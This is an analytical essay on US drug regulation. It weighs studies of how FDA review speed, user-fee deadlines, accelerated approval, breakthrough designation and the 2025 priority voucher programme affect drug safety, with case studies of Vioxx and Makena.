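Peltzman measured the effects of the 1962 law only in money. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, also estimated effects on health. They studied a change in the opposite direction, the 1992 law under which drug companies pay fees and the FDA works to review deadlines. They used drug sales, review times and withdrawals to estimate that faster access was worth $14 billion to $31 billion, which they convert into 140,000 to 310,000 life-years gained.

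They compared this with a loss of at most about 56,000 life-years from drugs that later proved unsafe. They meant this as an extreme upper bound, so they attributed every safety withdrawal since the 1992 law took effect to the law and assumed that the withdrawn drugs helped nobody.

The gains are less certain than they appear because nobody observed those life-years. They match the dollar estimate divided by $100,000 per life-year, and $7 billion to $11 billion of that estimate is gains to drug companies. Counting only consumers' gains would give 70,000 to 200,000 life-years, still more than the upper bound on losses. But the result also depends on the dollar value assigned to a life-year. In related work, Philipson and Sun put the safety cost at no more than $5.6 billion to $16.6 billion, a range that matches the same lost life-years valued at $100,000 and $300,000 each. At $300,000, the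 full gain of $14 billion to $31 billion would equal about 47,000 to 103,000 life-years, and the low end is below the upper bound on losses.

The bound on losses is doubtful too. Philipson and colleagues relied on side effects reported to the FDA, which suggested that the painkiller Vioxx had caused 1,349 deaths, but most side effects go unreported. In 2005, David Graham and colleagues used medical records from a large Californian health plan to estimate that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 serious heart attacks nationwide, 44% of them fatal. At the 16.2 life-years per death that Philipson and colleagues assume, even the lower figure means about 627,000 life-years lost to one drug, twice their highest estimate of the gains from faster review.

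An FDA official, Sandra Kweder, dismissed Graham's estimate of deaths as a mathematical model built on assumptions. It is also unclear how many of those deaths to attribute to faster review, since a slower review would have prevented them only if it had led the FDA to refuse Vioxx, restrict its use or shorten its time on the market. Still, a single widely used drug can reverse the result of the comparison, so it cannot establish that faster review saved lives overall.

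### Research that long trials discourage

Long trials also affect which drugs companies try to develop. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) examines this effect in cancer. A trial that must show longer survival finishes sooner when the patients are close to death, so trials of treatments for late-stage cancer are shorter than trials for early-stage cancer or prevention.

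Companies usually patent a drug before testing it in people, so a longer trial uses up more of the patent's fixed term. Suppose a company files a 20-year patent two years before its trial starts. A three-year trial leaves 15 years of protected sales, while a 15-year trial leaves three, ignoring review time and any extension. The drug with the longer trial might help patients far more and still be a worse investment. Budish and colleagues identify short-termism as a second possible cause, meaning that companies discount distant profits more heavily than society would.

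They find several kinds of evidence that private investment leans too far towards short projects, and the value of the life-years at stake appears large. Manufacturing Chemist's *Pharma companies 'underinvest' in long-term cancer research, study finds* notes that drugs for late-stage cancer are also cheaper to develop, so some of the imbalance would exist even if patents never expired.

Faster FDA review would do little about this, since the trial takes most of the time. Budish and colleagues analyse three remedies: research subsidies, changes to patents, and surrogate endpoints, which are measures other than survival that can show results sooner. Only surrogate endpoints shorten the wait, and they do so by accepting less direct evidence that patients will live longer. The loss is also hard to detect in studies of approval times, because a company that never starts a trial never files an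 application with the FDA.

### How strict approval should be

The 1962 law requires evidence that a drug works, but the amount of evidence worth waiting for should depend on the disease. By convention, drug trials are designed so that a useless drug would pass at most 2.5% of the time. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculate what that limit should be to minimise the expected harm from approving useless drugs and rejecting effective ones.

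An earlier version, *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015), sets out the method. Montazerhodjat and Lo measure the harm per patient of refusing an effective drug by the severity of the disease, on a scale from 0 to 1 based on deaths and disability. For the harm of approving a useless drug, they use the average severity of side effects from medical treatment, which they put at 0.07. They assume that a new drug has a 50% chance of working. They also count the harm a larger trial does by exposing more participants to a useless drug or delaying an effective one.

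A trial produces a score that averages zero for a useless drug and some higher number, d, for an effective one. The best pass mark is d/2 − ln(R)/d, where R is the harm of refusing an effective drug divided by the harm of approving a useless one. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, ln(R) is zero and the pass mark lies halfway between the two averages. For pancreatic cancer, R is about 10 and d is about 2.8, so the pass mark drops from 1.4 to roughly 0.6.

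| Trial | Severity of disease | Patients per group | Pass mark | Chance that a useless drug passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer, best design | 0.71 | 1,027 | 0.59 | 27.9% |
| Prostate cancer, best design | 0.05 | 2,414 | 2.25 | 1.2% |
| Conventional design with a 90% chance of passing an effective drug | Not considered | 1,345 | 1.96 | 2.5% |

The 2019 version gives ranges of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. By these figures, the conventional standard is far too strict for pancreatic cancer and somewhat too lenient for prostate cancer. Prostate cancer scores low on severity partly because good treatments already exist, so patients lose less if the FDA refuses a new one.

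These percentages depend heavily on the assumptions behind them. If pancreatic cancer drugs had a 60% chance of working instead of 50%, the best design would let a useless drug pass 51.2% of the time, according to Montazerhodjat and Lo. A lower chance would call for a stricter test. The policy itself might lower the 50% figure, because companies would have more reason to submit weak drugs if over a quarter of useless ones passed. The calculation also uses a single value for side effects, although some cancer drugs are much more toxic than the average treatment.

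Isakov and colleagues use Bayesian methods, which combine trial results with prior estimates of whether a drug works. The FDA has issued draft guidance on these methods, but the first approach it proposes still calibrates trials to a set rate of false approvals (*FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials*, 2026).

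## US drug review deadlines since 1992

Under the 1962 law, a new drug stayed off the market until the FDA approved it, so a slow review did the agency little harm. Congress changed that with the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992. Companies now pay the FDA to review their drugs, and the FDA commits to finishing most reviews by a set date. Economists and doctors have since used the Act to study how faster review affects drug safety, and they disagree.

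### Fees in return for deadlines

A company paid $100,000 to submit an application in 1993 and about $2.4 million in 2016, according to *U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, a review for emergency physicians. The National Academies report that fees supplied 42.5% of the FDA drug centre's budget by 2006. Congress must renew the Act every five years. Before each renewal, the FDA writes a "commitment letter" offering performance goals in exchange for further fees, as *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency* describes.

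The review period starts when the company submits its application. The FDA has six months to review a "priority" drug, one it expects to be a significant advance on existing treatments. For other drugs, the deadline was 12 months until a 1997 law shortened it to ten. The FDA is supposed to meet the deadline for 90% of applications. Grabowski and Wang (2008) explain in *Do Faster FDA Drug Reviews Adversely Affect Patient Safety?* that the FDA can meet the deadline without approving the drug, by sending either a refusal or a notice that it could approve the drug once the company fixes certain problems.

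Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues note in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012) that when the FDA misses deadlines, it risks embarrassment, pressure from Congress and the loss of tens of millions of dollars in fees that pay its staff. Once a drug has missed its deadline, though, it can no longer count towards the annual goal, so the FDA has much less reason to hurry.

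The median review time fell from 26.6 months before the Act to 12.9 months over the next two decades and 9.9 months between 2012 and 2022 (*Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*). Review times were already falling, so some of this decline would have happened without the Act. Grabowski and Wang cite an estimate that the Act accounts for about two-thirds of the decline between 1992 and 2002.

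The fees also paid for more reviewers. The drug centre grew from 1,041 employees in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005, so the FDA had more people to do the work even though it spent fewer months on each application. Having less time should make reviewers miss more problems, but theory alone can't settle whether the extra staff would outweigh that effect.

### Approvals just before the deadline

Carpenter and colleagues first asked whether the deadlines changed the timing of FDA approvals. Using data on 1,034 new drugs approved between 1950 and 2008, they estimated the chance that a drug still under review would be approved in each month. Under the six-month deadline, a priority drug was about eight times as likely to be approved in month six as in month four, and about twelve times as likely as in month eight, a peak that did not exist before the Act.

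Approvals of ordinary drugs clustered around month 12 when the deadline was 12 months. When the deadline moved to 10 months, approvals in month 10 jumped. The drop after month 10 was too small to distinguish from chance, but the peak moved with the deadline, which is strong evidence that the deadline caused the peak.

They then looked at what happened after approval to 337 drugs approved from 1993 to 2007, comparing those approved in the last two months before a deadline with the rest. Their model controlled for the disease, the year of submission, priority status, the number of drugs already treating the condition and the company's number of previous approvals.

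The drugs approved just before a deadline had worse safety records. The odds ratio was 3.27 for a new boxed warning, the most severe kind the FDA puts on a label, and 6.92 for withdrawal on safety grounds. These drugs also had about 70% more safety alerts. Companies were somewhat more likely to discontinue a dosage form of these drugs, but that difference could be due to chance.

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 10% chance means odds of 1 to 9. Carpenter and colleagues misread their odds ratio of 3.27 when they write that the probability of a new boxed warning is 3.27 times greater, which is wrong unless such warnings are very rare. The probability implied by an odds ratio depends on how common the event is among the other drugs.

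| Event | Chance for other drugs (assumed) | Odds ratio | Implied chance near the deadline | Ratio of the two chances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New boxed warning | 10% | 3.27 | 27% | 2.7 |
| New boxed warning | 30% | 3.27 | 58% | 1.9 |
| Safety withdrawal | 3% | 6.92 | 18% | 5.9 |

The estimates are also imprecise because few drugs are ever withdrawn. Based on the paper's standard errors, the plausible range for the odds ratio is 1.2 to 8.7 for warnings and 1.5 to 32 for withdrawals. The study is therefore better evidence that near-deadline drugs did worse than it is of the size of the difference.

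Carpenter and colleagues suspect the cause lies in the last weeks of a review, when the FDA consults outside advisers and settles the wording of the label. In a 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general, FDA staff complained that they had too little time at this stage. Drugs reviewed under deadlines were less likely to go before an advisory committee than drugs reviewed without them. Among drugs with deadlines, those approved just before the deadline also seemed less likely to go before a committee, but this result was statistically significant in only one of two models.

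### The FDA's objection

In 2008, Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn published a study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that linked approvals at the deadline to later safety problems. Clark Nardinelli and two FDA colleagues disputed it in a letter to the journal. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) cites the letter as a challenge to the robustness of the finding. Carpenter's 2012 study covered a longer period, tried other time windows and matched near-deadline drugs with similar ones. The results varied somewhat between methods, but none showed near-deadline drugs doing significantly better.

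Nardinelli and one of the other letter writers returned to the question in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals* (Schick, Miller and colleagues, 2017). They used an internal FDA database of more than 200 drugs submitted since November 1997 and launched before 2010. Of these, 11 were later withdrawn for safety reasons and 30 received a new boxed warning, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. Neither the size of the clinical trials nor how close approval came to the deadline helped predict which drugs would be withdrawn or receive a new boxed warning.

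With so few events, a study can easily miss a real effect, particularly on withdrawals. Schick and colleagues also conclude that later safety problems cannot be detected during review and so might be unavoidable with the data reviewers currently get. This goes further than their evidence, because they tested characteristics that are easy to quantify, and a reviewer with an extra month would spend it on details that are hard to measure this way.

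A third study found an effect between the other two. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing et al., 2017) followed 222 drugs and biological products approved from 2001 to 2010, of which 71 (32%) had a post-market safety event. Products approved near the deadline had 1.9 times the event rate of the others, with a plausible range of 1.2 to 3.1. That is well below what the 2012 odds ratios might suggest, though the 2017 measure includes milder events such as safety alerts.

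### Whether the deadline or the drug is to blame

According to *News Briefs*, near-deadline drugs in the 2008 study had withdrawals and serious warnings at up to five times the rate of drugs that were approved sooner or missed the deadline. Near-deadline drugs may simply be riskier, because reviewers are likely to use all the available time on drugs that worry them. But if that were the full explanation, the drugs that missed the deadline should have had the worst records. Those drugs may have been safer because the FDA had sent them back and the companies had fixed the problems, which would support the case for taking longer.

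Cohen and colleagues avoid much of this difficulty by studying a deadline unrelated to the drug. They found that regulators in several countries approve unusually many drugs in December. The month accounts for 15% of US approvals and 21% of those in their sample from Europe and Asia, compared with about 8% if approvals were spread evenly over the year. No rule requires this, and the FDA's financial year ends in September. Cohen and colleagues think regulators are trying to finish pending work before the year ends. Approvals also rise in the week before Thanksgiving in the United States, and before Lunar New Year in China, Japan and South Korea, but neither rise occurs elsewhere.

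Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reports of side effects than drugs for the same disease approved in other months of that year. The European estimate is fairly firm, but the American one is borderline. The gap was wider in years when an unusually large share of approvals came in December.

Cohen and colleagues then checked whether drugs approved in December were different to begin with. They were no more novel, and the gap remained after allowing for market size and priority status. American drugs that the FDA approved in December had more side effects than others, but those whose deadline fell in December did not. This suggests that companies were not timing risky applications to come due in December in the hope of an easy review.

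From these figures Cohen and colleagues estimate that rushed review causes between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year in the United States and the European Union. For the low figure, they assume that each of 77 December approvals a year leads to 20% more reports than the average of about 1,200 per drug, and that 7.6% of the extra reports are deaths. They also assume that the drug caused every reported death, which is unlikely, and they leave out patients who benefited from getting a drug sooner. I would put little weight on the number of deaths, but the December pattern is the best evidence that haste makes reviews worse, because the time of year has no obvious connection with how dangerous a drug is.

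### Whether shorter reviews mean more side effects

A review's total length does not determine whether it is rushed at the end. Two other studies looked at total length and reached opposite conclusions.

Olson (2008), in *The risk we bear*, studied 310 drugs approved from 1990 to 2001 and found that faster reviews were associated with more harm. The FDA received reports of 96,751 serious reactions to these drugs within two years of approval, including 17,797 deaths. According to *Faster new drug review is linked to more adverse drug reactions*, a summary by the federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, a review ten months shorter was associated with 12% more serious reactions and 11% more deaths. For an average drug in the sample, that is about 37 more serious reactions and six more deaths over two years.

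Grabowski and Wang studied 293 drugs approved from 1992 to 2002 and found no significant link between review time and serious reactions. Olson's earlier work had found a link, and they attributed the difference mainly to two controls they had added, which were how long a drug had been on sale abroad before it reached the United States and whether it carried a boxed warning at approval. A boxed warning at approval indicates that the FDA knew of a serious risk and judged the benefits worth it. But Olson controlled for both factors in a 2008 study and still found a link, so those controls can't explain the remaining disagreement.

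Some of the difference between the studies disappears when the sizes of their estimates are compared. In one version of Grabowski and Wang's model, each month of review has the same proportional effect, so its coefficients can be scaled to give an effect for Olson's ten months.

| | Olson | Grabowski and Wang |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 310, approved 1990–2001 | 293, approved 1992–2002 |
| Measure of how many people used each drug | National survey of medical spending | Retail and hospital sales |
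| Serious reactions if review is ten months shorter | 12% more | About 6% more (plausible range: 2% fewer to 15% more) |
| Deaths if review is ten months shorter | 11% more | About 10% more |

Grabowski and Wang's results are compatible with no effect and with one as large as Olson's 12%, which lies within their range. Their estimate for deaths was statistically significant in this version, but they suspected that a few unusual drugs produced it, because it disappeared when they used the logarithm of review time.

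The years covered may explain more of the gap. When Grabowski and Wang kept only drugs submitted after the Act took effect, the estimate for serious reactions dropped to about 2%, again with a wide range. Olson's sample starts in 1990, so it includes more of the very slow reviews from before the Act. Cutting a review from 40 months to 20 might have a different effect from cutting it from 14 to 10, but both studies fit one relationship to all of these changes.

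Both also depend on voluntary reports. Doctors report only some of the reactions they see, may report more of them when a drug is new and interesting, and often can't tell whether the drug caused them.

Grabowski and Wang's clearest result is that drugs launched in the United States a year after their first launch elsewhere had about 20 fewer serious reactions a year than drugs launched in the United States first, compared with an average of 60. By then, use abroad had revealed some of the dangers, as it did with thalidomide. Faster American review has made these later launches rarer. According to the review for emergency physicians, 2% to 3% of new drugs were launched first in the United States in the 1980s, and 60% were in 1998. Some of the loss of safety from faster review may therefore come from having less evidence from other countries, even if FDA reviewers are as careful as before.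 Waiting for that evidence shifts the risk to patients abroad, with no gain for the world as a whole.

### Before and after the Act

In *Era of faster FDA drug approval has also seen increased black-box warnings*, Frank and colleagues (2014) made a simpler comparison of drugs approved before and after the Act. For every 100 drugs approved before it, 21.2 later received a new boxed warning or left the market for safety reasons, compared with 26.7 for those approved after it, an increase of about a quarter. A commentary by one of the researchers, published by the doctors' campaign group PNHP, gives the sample as 748 drugs approved between 1975 and 2009, with up to 16 years of follow-up.

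The comparison can't show that faster review caused the rise. The FDA may have become more willing to issue warnings or better at spotting problems, and the mix of drugs changed. A single decision can also add a warning to a whole class of drugs. Healio (2014) reports that anti-inflammatory painkillers and antidepressants accounted for 30% of the label changes. When Frank and colleagues left these classes out, the rate after the Act was still 27.4 per 100.

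Other studies, which Grabowski and Wang cite, found that the share of drugs withdrawn did not change after the Act. This conflicts only weakly with the higher rate of boxed warnings, because withdrawals are much rarer and a modest increase in them would be hard to detect. The higher rate of warnings does not by itself show that the Act was a mistake, because it has to be weighed against Philipson and colleagues' estimate of the life-years gained from faster access.

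### When long reviews go with early trouble

The most recent study, *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions* (Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues, 2026), seems to point the other way. It followed 560 drugs approved from 2001 to 2019. The FDA took a safety action (a withdrawal, a new boxed warning or a safety communication) on 130 of them, or 23%. For the 260 drugs approved after October 2013, the study also examined which features were associated with earlier action.

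Drugs reviewed for more than 400 days had their first safety action in about a sixth of the time it took for comparable drugs with shorter reviews (a time ratio of 0.16). If a drug with a shorter review would have gone ten years before its first safety action, one reviewed for more than 400 days would have gone about 19 months. The range around that figure runs from about four months to more than seven years, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Downing and colleagues had found something similar among older drugs, where those reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the usual rate of safety events.

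These results are more likely to reflect selection than to show that careful review makes drugs more dangerous. A review of more than 400 days misses the normal deadline, and the FDA tends to let that happen when something in the application worries it. If the concern was justified, the same problem is likely to appear soon after patients start taking the drug.

Another result in the same study supports this reading. The FDA also acted earlier on drugs for which it had ordered a safety study at approval, with a time ratio of 0.35. The FDA orders a study because it already has doubts about a drug, and the study then helps reveal any harm, so the earlier action does not mean that the order made the drug harmful. The FDA also acted earlier on drugs with breakthrough designation, a fast route for promising treatments, so the drugs with early problems included some that it had hurried along and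 some that it had held back.

In Grabowski and Wang's data, the drug with the highest rate of serious reactions per dose sold was Mifeprex, an abortion pill that the FDA took 54 months to approve. Political controversy caused much of the delay, and the rate looks high partly because each patient takes only one pill. In a simple plot of side effects against review time, Mifeprex makes longer reviews look more harmful, although its case is not evidence that the long review made the pill riskier.

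The same bias can hide harm caused by faster review. If riskier drugs get longer reviews, this can offset the harm from haste in the data, and a study may find no link between speed and harm. Olson's study and Grabowski and Wang's study both controlled for novelty and known risks, but neither could control for what reviewers had noticed in the files.

### Vioxx

*News Briefs* notes that the painkiller Vioxx was among the drugs the FDA approved at its deadline. The agency gave it a six-month priority review and approved it in May 1999. Merck withdrew it in September 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. David Graham estimated that it had caused at least 88,000 serious heart attacks by then.

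In 2007 Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the American lawsuits over Vioxx. That was nearly two years of sales at the 2003 rate of about $2.5 billion. Another six months of review would have cost Merck about $1.25 billion in revenue at that rate, and probably less, since a new drug's sales take time to peak. If six months had been enough to find the danger, the delay would have left both Merck and its patients better off.

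Six months would probably not have been enough, because reviewers who spent longer on the same application would still have had the same short trials. Grabowski and Wang point out that pre-approval trials normally can't detect reactions that affect fewer than one patient in 1,000. These trials are also poor at finding harms that take a long time to develop.

While the FDA was reviewing Vioxx, however, Merck was starting a trial called VIGOR, which compared the drug with naproxen, an older painkiller, in about 8,000 people with arthritis. The results arrived in March 2000, ten months after approval. About 0.4% of the patients on Vioxx had heart attacks, against 0.1% of those on naproxen. A review ten months longer would have included these results.

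It is much less clear that the FDA would have refused the drug. VIGOR had no placebo group, and Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart. The FDA did not add the heart risk to the label until April 2002, two years after the results came in. A somewhat longer review in 1999 might therefore have ended in the same approval with a stronger warning. That warning could still have prevented some heart attacks if doctors had not prescribed Vioxx to patients with heart problems.

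A trial called APPROVe settled the question. It gave about 2,600 people either Vioxx or a placebo to test whether the drug prevented growths in the bowel. The rate of heart attacks, strokes and other clotting problems was roughly twice as high on Vioxx, and the difference became clear only after 18 months of treatment. APPROVe was smaller than VIGOR, but it had a placebo group and lasted for years. To find the danger before approval, the FDA would have had to ask Merck for a similar trial, which would have added years of testing without changing the review deadline. Meanwhile, people with arthritis would have kept taking older painkillers, which in VIGOR caused about twice as many serious stomach problems as Vioxx.

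## Faster routes for selected US drugs, 1992 to 2026

The FDA can get a drug to patients sooner by reviewing the application faster, which gives reviewers less time with the same evidence, or by letting the company finish its trials sooner, which leaves reviewers with less evidence. Five main routes do one or the other for selected drugs, and a drug can use several at once.

| Route | Began | What it mainly shortens | How it works |
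|---|---|---|---|
| Priority review | 1992 | Review | Six-month deadline instead of ten |
| Accelerated approval | 1992 | Trials | The FDA accepts an early sign of benefit, and proof comes after sale |
| Fast track | 1997 | Both | More contact with the FDA, which can review parts of the application as they arrive |
| Breakthrough designation | 2012 | Trials | Senior FDA staff advise on trial design |
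| National priority voucher | 2025 | Review | The FDA promises a decision in one to two months |

Drugs on these routes are not always approved sooner. *FDA Facilitated Regulatory Pathways* reports a median of 2,620 days from the application to start human trials to final approval for drugs that used at least one fast route, and 2,513 days for the rest. Drugs that combined breakthrough designation, priority review and accelerated approval took 1,624 days, but those with priority review alone took 3,757. Priority review cannot have caused the longer development time, because the FDA grants it only after the trials are over.

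Safety studies that pool the routes are also hard to interpret. The Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, cites a study by Mostaghim, Gagne and Kesselheim of drugs approved from 1997 to 2014 (CSPI, 2026). Drugs on fast routes had 38% more safety changes to their labels than the others. Shorter trials, shorter reviews or riskier drugs could each explain the difference.

### Accelerated approval and Makena

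Under accelerated approval, a company can rely on a surrogate endpoint instead of direct proof that patients benefit. An HIV drug, for example, can qualify by reducing the amount of virus in the blood. The company normally has to confirm the benefit in a further trial after the drug goes on sale.

In February 2011, the FDA approved Makena, a weekly injection meant to prevent premature birth, based on a trial in 463 women who had previously given birth early. Of those on the drug, 37% delivered before 37 weeks, compared with 55% of those on placebo. The purpose of preventing early birth is to have healthier babies, so the FDA required a larger trial to check whether Makena improved their health. About 1,700 women took part, and the results came out in 2019, eight years after approval. Makena had neither reduced births before 35 weeks (11.0%, against 11.5% on placebo) nor improved the babies'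 health.

The answer took eight years partly because approval had made the missing evidence harder to collect. American women could already get Makena from their doctors, so they had little reason to join a trial that might give them a placebo, and the company recruited most of the participants abroad.

The FDA took another three and a half years to act on the answer. Its drug centre proposed withdrawing Makena in October 2020, the company contested this, and the FDA held a hearing two years later. It withdrew approval in April 2023. In Ottaviani and Wickelgren's model of release and reversal, everyone learns a product's true effect soon after release. But doctors learned little from ordinary use of Makena, because a woman who delivers on time after the injections might have done so without them.

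The maker of lutropin alfa, a fertility drug, never proved the drug's benefit. The company told the FDA that the trial it had agreed to was not feasible and asked the agency to withdraw the approval, which ended in 2016. Lutropin alfa is one of the two ingredients of Pergoveris, which received a priority voucher in October 2025.

In December 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval, and gave it a quicker procedure for withdrawing drugs that fail.

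### Two studies of breakthrough designation

Breakthrough designation is for drugs that treat serious conditions and have strong early evidence of improving on existing treatments. Senior FDA staff advise the company on which outcomes to measure, which patients to enrol and what to compare the drug with. The legal standard for approval stays the same, but early advice can spare a company an unnecessary trial, for instance if the FDA agrees that a comparison with past patients is enough.

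*Regulatory Incentives for Innovation* (Chandra, Kao and colleagues, 2026) found that the breakthrough designation cut clinical development time by 23% and did not make the drugs less safe. One of the four researchers works at the FDA. A 2022 version of the paper, with the same title, describes the method. For 60 breakthrough drugs, the researchers looked for similar drugs from before the programme that would probably have qualified. They matched on drug type, disease area, other fast routes used, any boxed warning at approval and company type, and found 23 counterparts. They used the same matching for 167 drugs without the designation and found 109 counterparts.

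They then compared how the two groups had changed over time, a method called difference-in-differences. Changes common to both groups, such as slower drug development or more side-effect reporting, would cancel out. As a check, they confirmed that the designation had no effect on review time, which it was not designed to change. Priority review shortened review time but had no significant effect on development time. They estimated that the designation saved a company over $5 million per drug in the last phase of trials alone.

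They measured safety over periods of two to six months after approval by dividing the number of side effects reported to the FDA by the number of prescriptions in a large insurance database.

Tyagi and Shah (2025), in *The Impact of Breakthrough Therapy Designation on Drug Safety*, reached the opposite conclusion. They studied 327 drugs approved between 2012 and 2019 and counted the serious adverse events, such as deaths and hospital stays, linked to each drug per year. Breakthrough drugs had 1,722 more of these events a year than other drugs. This difference is 2.7 times the annual average, which implies an average of about 640.

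They used an instrumental variable, something that affects whether a drug gets the designation but has no other connection with its safety. A good instrument works somewhat like a lottery and removes the effect of differences between the drugs, though a poor one can leave much of that effect in the result.

### Why the studies disagree

One possible explanation is that more patients used breakthrough drugs, since Tyagi and Shah counted events while Chandra and colleagues calculated a rate. A drug that seriously harms one patient in 100 causes 640 events among 64,000 patients and about 2,360 among 236,000. Wider use would explain the whole gap only if breakthrough drugs had almost four times as many users. But according to a University of Illinois press release, Tyagi and Shah adjusted for sales volume, which should remove much of this effect. Some of it may remain because sales are an imperfect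 measure of the number of patients.

The comparison drugs probably matter more. Breakthrough drugs are more often cancer drugs, and people with cancer have many serious medical events whatever they take. A simple comparison in Chandra and colleagues' data also showed more reported side effects per user for breakthrough drugs. After matching, drugs of this type still had higher rates, but the gap did not grow significantly once the designation existed, so it is not evidence against the programme. Chandra and colleagues also cite a 2018 study by Hwang and colleagues that compared only cancer drugs and found, in a small sample, similar levels of side effects in trials of breakthrough and other drugs.

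Tyagi and Shah compared drugs from the same years and adjusted for the drugs' characteristics and trial designs. If those adjustments and the instrument did not fully account for sicker patients, the disease rather than the designation caused some of the 1,722 events.

Chandra and colleagues' study could also have missed real harm because of the outcome it used. They measured harm over six months at most, whereas the danger of the painkiller Vioxx became clear only after 18 months of treatment. In their simple comparison, the gap widened as they extended the period from two months to six. Their data also included minor complaints such as headaches, which could hide a rise in rarer, serious events. Yearly counts include later harm, but they also include harm from uses that the FDA approves later, for which the drug may not have the designation. Chandra and colleagues kept the period short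 partly to exclude harm from those later uses.

Differences between the drugs probably explain most of the gap, because advice on trial design seems unlikely to nearly quadruple serious events among otherwise similar drugs. The designation could still be harmful, since the matched comparison relies on only 23 earlier drugs and could miss a moderate increase in risk. A better test would compare serious events per patient over several years among drugs for the same disease.

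### The safety tool that seemed to work

Tyagi and Shah also examined two tools the FDA uses to manage known risks. One is the boxed warning, which relies on doctors to act on it. The other is a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS), a safety plan that the company must carry out and that may limit who can prescribe the drug.

Breakthrough drugs with a REMS had 875 fewer serious events a year than breakthrough drugs without one, about half the estimated gap. Boxed warnings made no significant difference. Tyagi suggests that doctors pay less attention to warnings on a drug they consider transformative. Consistent with this, Kesselheim and colleagues found in a 2016 survey that doctors often overestimate how well "breakthrough" drugs work.

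Tyagi and Shah want the FDA to consider requiring a REMS for every breakthrough drug. The FDA tends to require these plans for drugs it already considers dangerous, which should make the plans look less effective than they are. This supports Tyagi and Shah's finding. But a REMS can also reduce the number of adverse events by discouraging doctors from prescribing the drug. Some patients would then lose a useful treatment, and the count would not show it.

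### Decisions in one to two months

FDA commissioner Marty Makary announced the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher in June 2025. The FDA promises voucher holders a decision in one to two months instead of the usual ten to twelve. Each voucher is tied to a particular application, and companies cannot sell their vouchers.

The American Action Forum points out in *Assessing the FDA's Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* that Congress wrote the older fast routes into law and based them on medical need. Congress did not create the voucher, and a drug can qualify for it through a lower price or American manufacturing. The first drug approved under the program was Augmentin XR, an antibiotic dating from 2002, which qualified because the company would make it in the United States.

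Much of the time saved depends on starting early. In a fact sheet, the FDA asks companies to send their manufacturing data and proposed label at least 60 days before the last part of the application. Reviewers discuss their recommendation with a council of senior officials, and the relevant FDA centre decides. The deadlines are targets that the FDA can extend.

By November 2026 the FDA had awarded 22 vouchers and approved 12 of the drugs. It rejected one, bitopertin, a treatment for a rare disease that makes the skin extremely sensitive to sunlight. That decision took four months, according to BioSpace's *9 Months In, FDA's New Priority Voucher Program Still Clouded With Uncertainty* (2026).

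### When the clock starts

Makary called some of these approvals record-breaking. The news service AgencyIQ objected that he counted review time from filing, which made the reviews look shorter than earlier ones counted from submission (Eglovitch, 2026, *This Week at FDA*). The FDA formally files an application only after checking that it is complete enough to review, usually about two months after submission.

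The same difference appears in FDA documents on Otarmeni, a gene therapy for an inherited form of deafness. In its announcement, the FDA counted 61 days from filing to approval. Its review memo shows that it received the application on December 23, 2025, and approved it on April 23, 2026, 121 days later.

| Drug | Treats | Days from filing | Days from submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernexeos | Lung cancer | 44 | 104 |
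| Tec-Dara | Multiple myeloma, a blood cancer | 55 | 90 |
| Otarmeni | Inherited deafness | 61 | 121 |

Counting from submission is fairer, because patients are waiting during those two months too. This count still leaves out any work reviewers do on parts of the application that arrive early. CSPI's average of 102 days for the first seven approvals counts from the announcement of the voucher instead. For Otarmeni, that announcement came more than two months before the application. For Bizengri, a cancer drug, it came three days before approval, so the voucher can hardly have sped up the review.

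The reviews were still fast. Otarmeni was approved four months before its normal deadline of August 23, 2026. The weight-loss pill Foundayo was approved 50 days after filing and 294 days before its deadline, according to FDA's *Action marks the fastest approval of an NME since 2002* (2026). Most of the other drugs in the table could have had a six-month priority review without the voucher, so comparing their reviews with the standard ten to twelve months exaggerates how much time the voucher saved.

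### Objections and the FDA's defence

CSPI argues that such short reviews leave too little time to resolve problems. Under the FDA's staff guide, the council meets one to two weeks before the target date to discuss whether to approve a drug, and a senior medical officer may receive the background papers only three to five days before the meeting. Jama Pitman, a regulatory specialist at a psychedelics research company, told BioSpace that two months would be too short to examine whether a surrogate endpoint predicts a benefit.

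Fast reviews also take staff away from other drugs. According to a report by the news site STAT, cited by CSPI, the FDA's dermatology division had to work exclusively on bitopertin and eventually asked for more time. If other applications wait longer as a result, the voucher delays treatment for other patients, and the approval times of voucher drugs do not reflect that delay.

Other critics object to political influence. Ten of the 22 drugs belong to companies that made pricing deals with the White House, and CSPI found no stated reason for 13 of the awards. In April 2026 President Trump ordered the FDA to give vouchers to suitable psychedelic drugs, and six days later the agency awarded three. STAT also reported that FDA staff had complained that the programme had become a means of political interference.

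Interference can also slow an approval. BioSpace's *FDA's new voucher program hints at broader policy agenda making many uncomfortable* describes an internal FDA memo about Tzield, a diabetes drug. Tracy Beth Høeg, then acting head of the drug centre, objected to the drug at four review meetings, although the review team and the council favoured approval. Tzield's maker, Sanofi, reportedly asked to leave the programme. The FDA approved the drug in June 2026, after Høeg had left the post.

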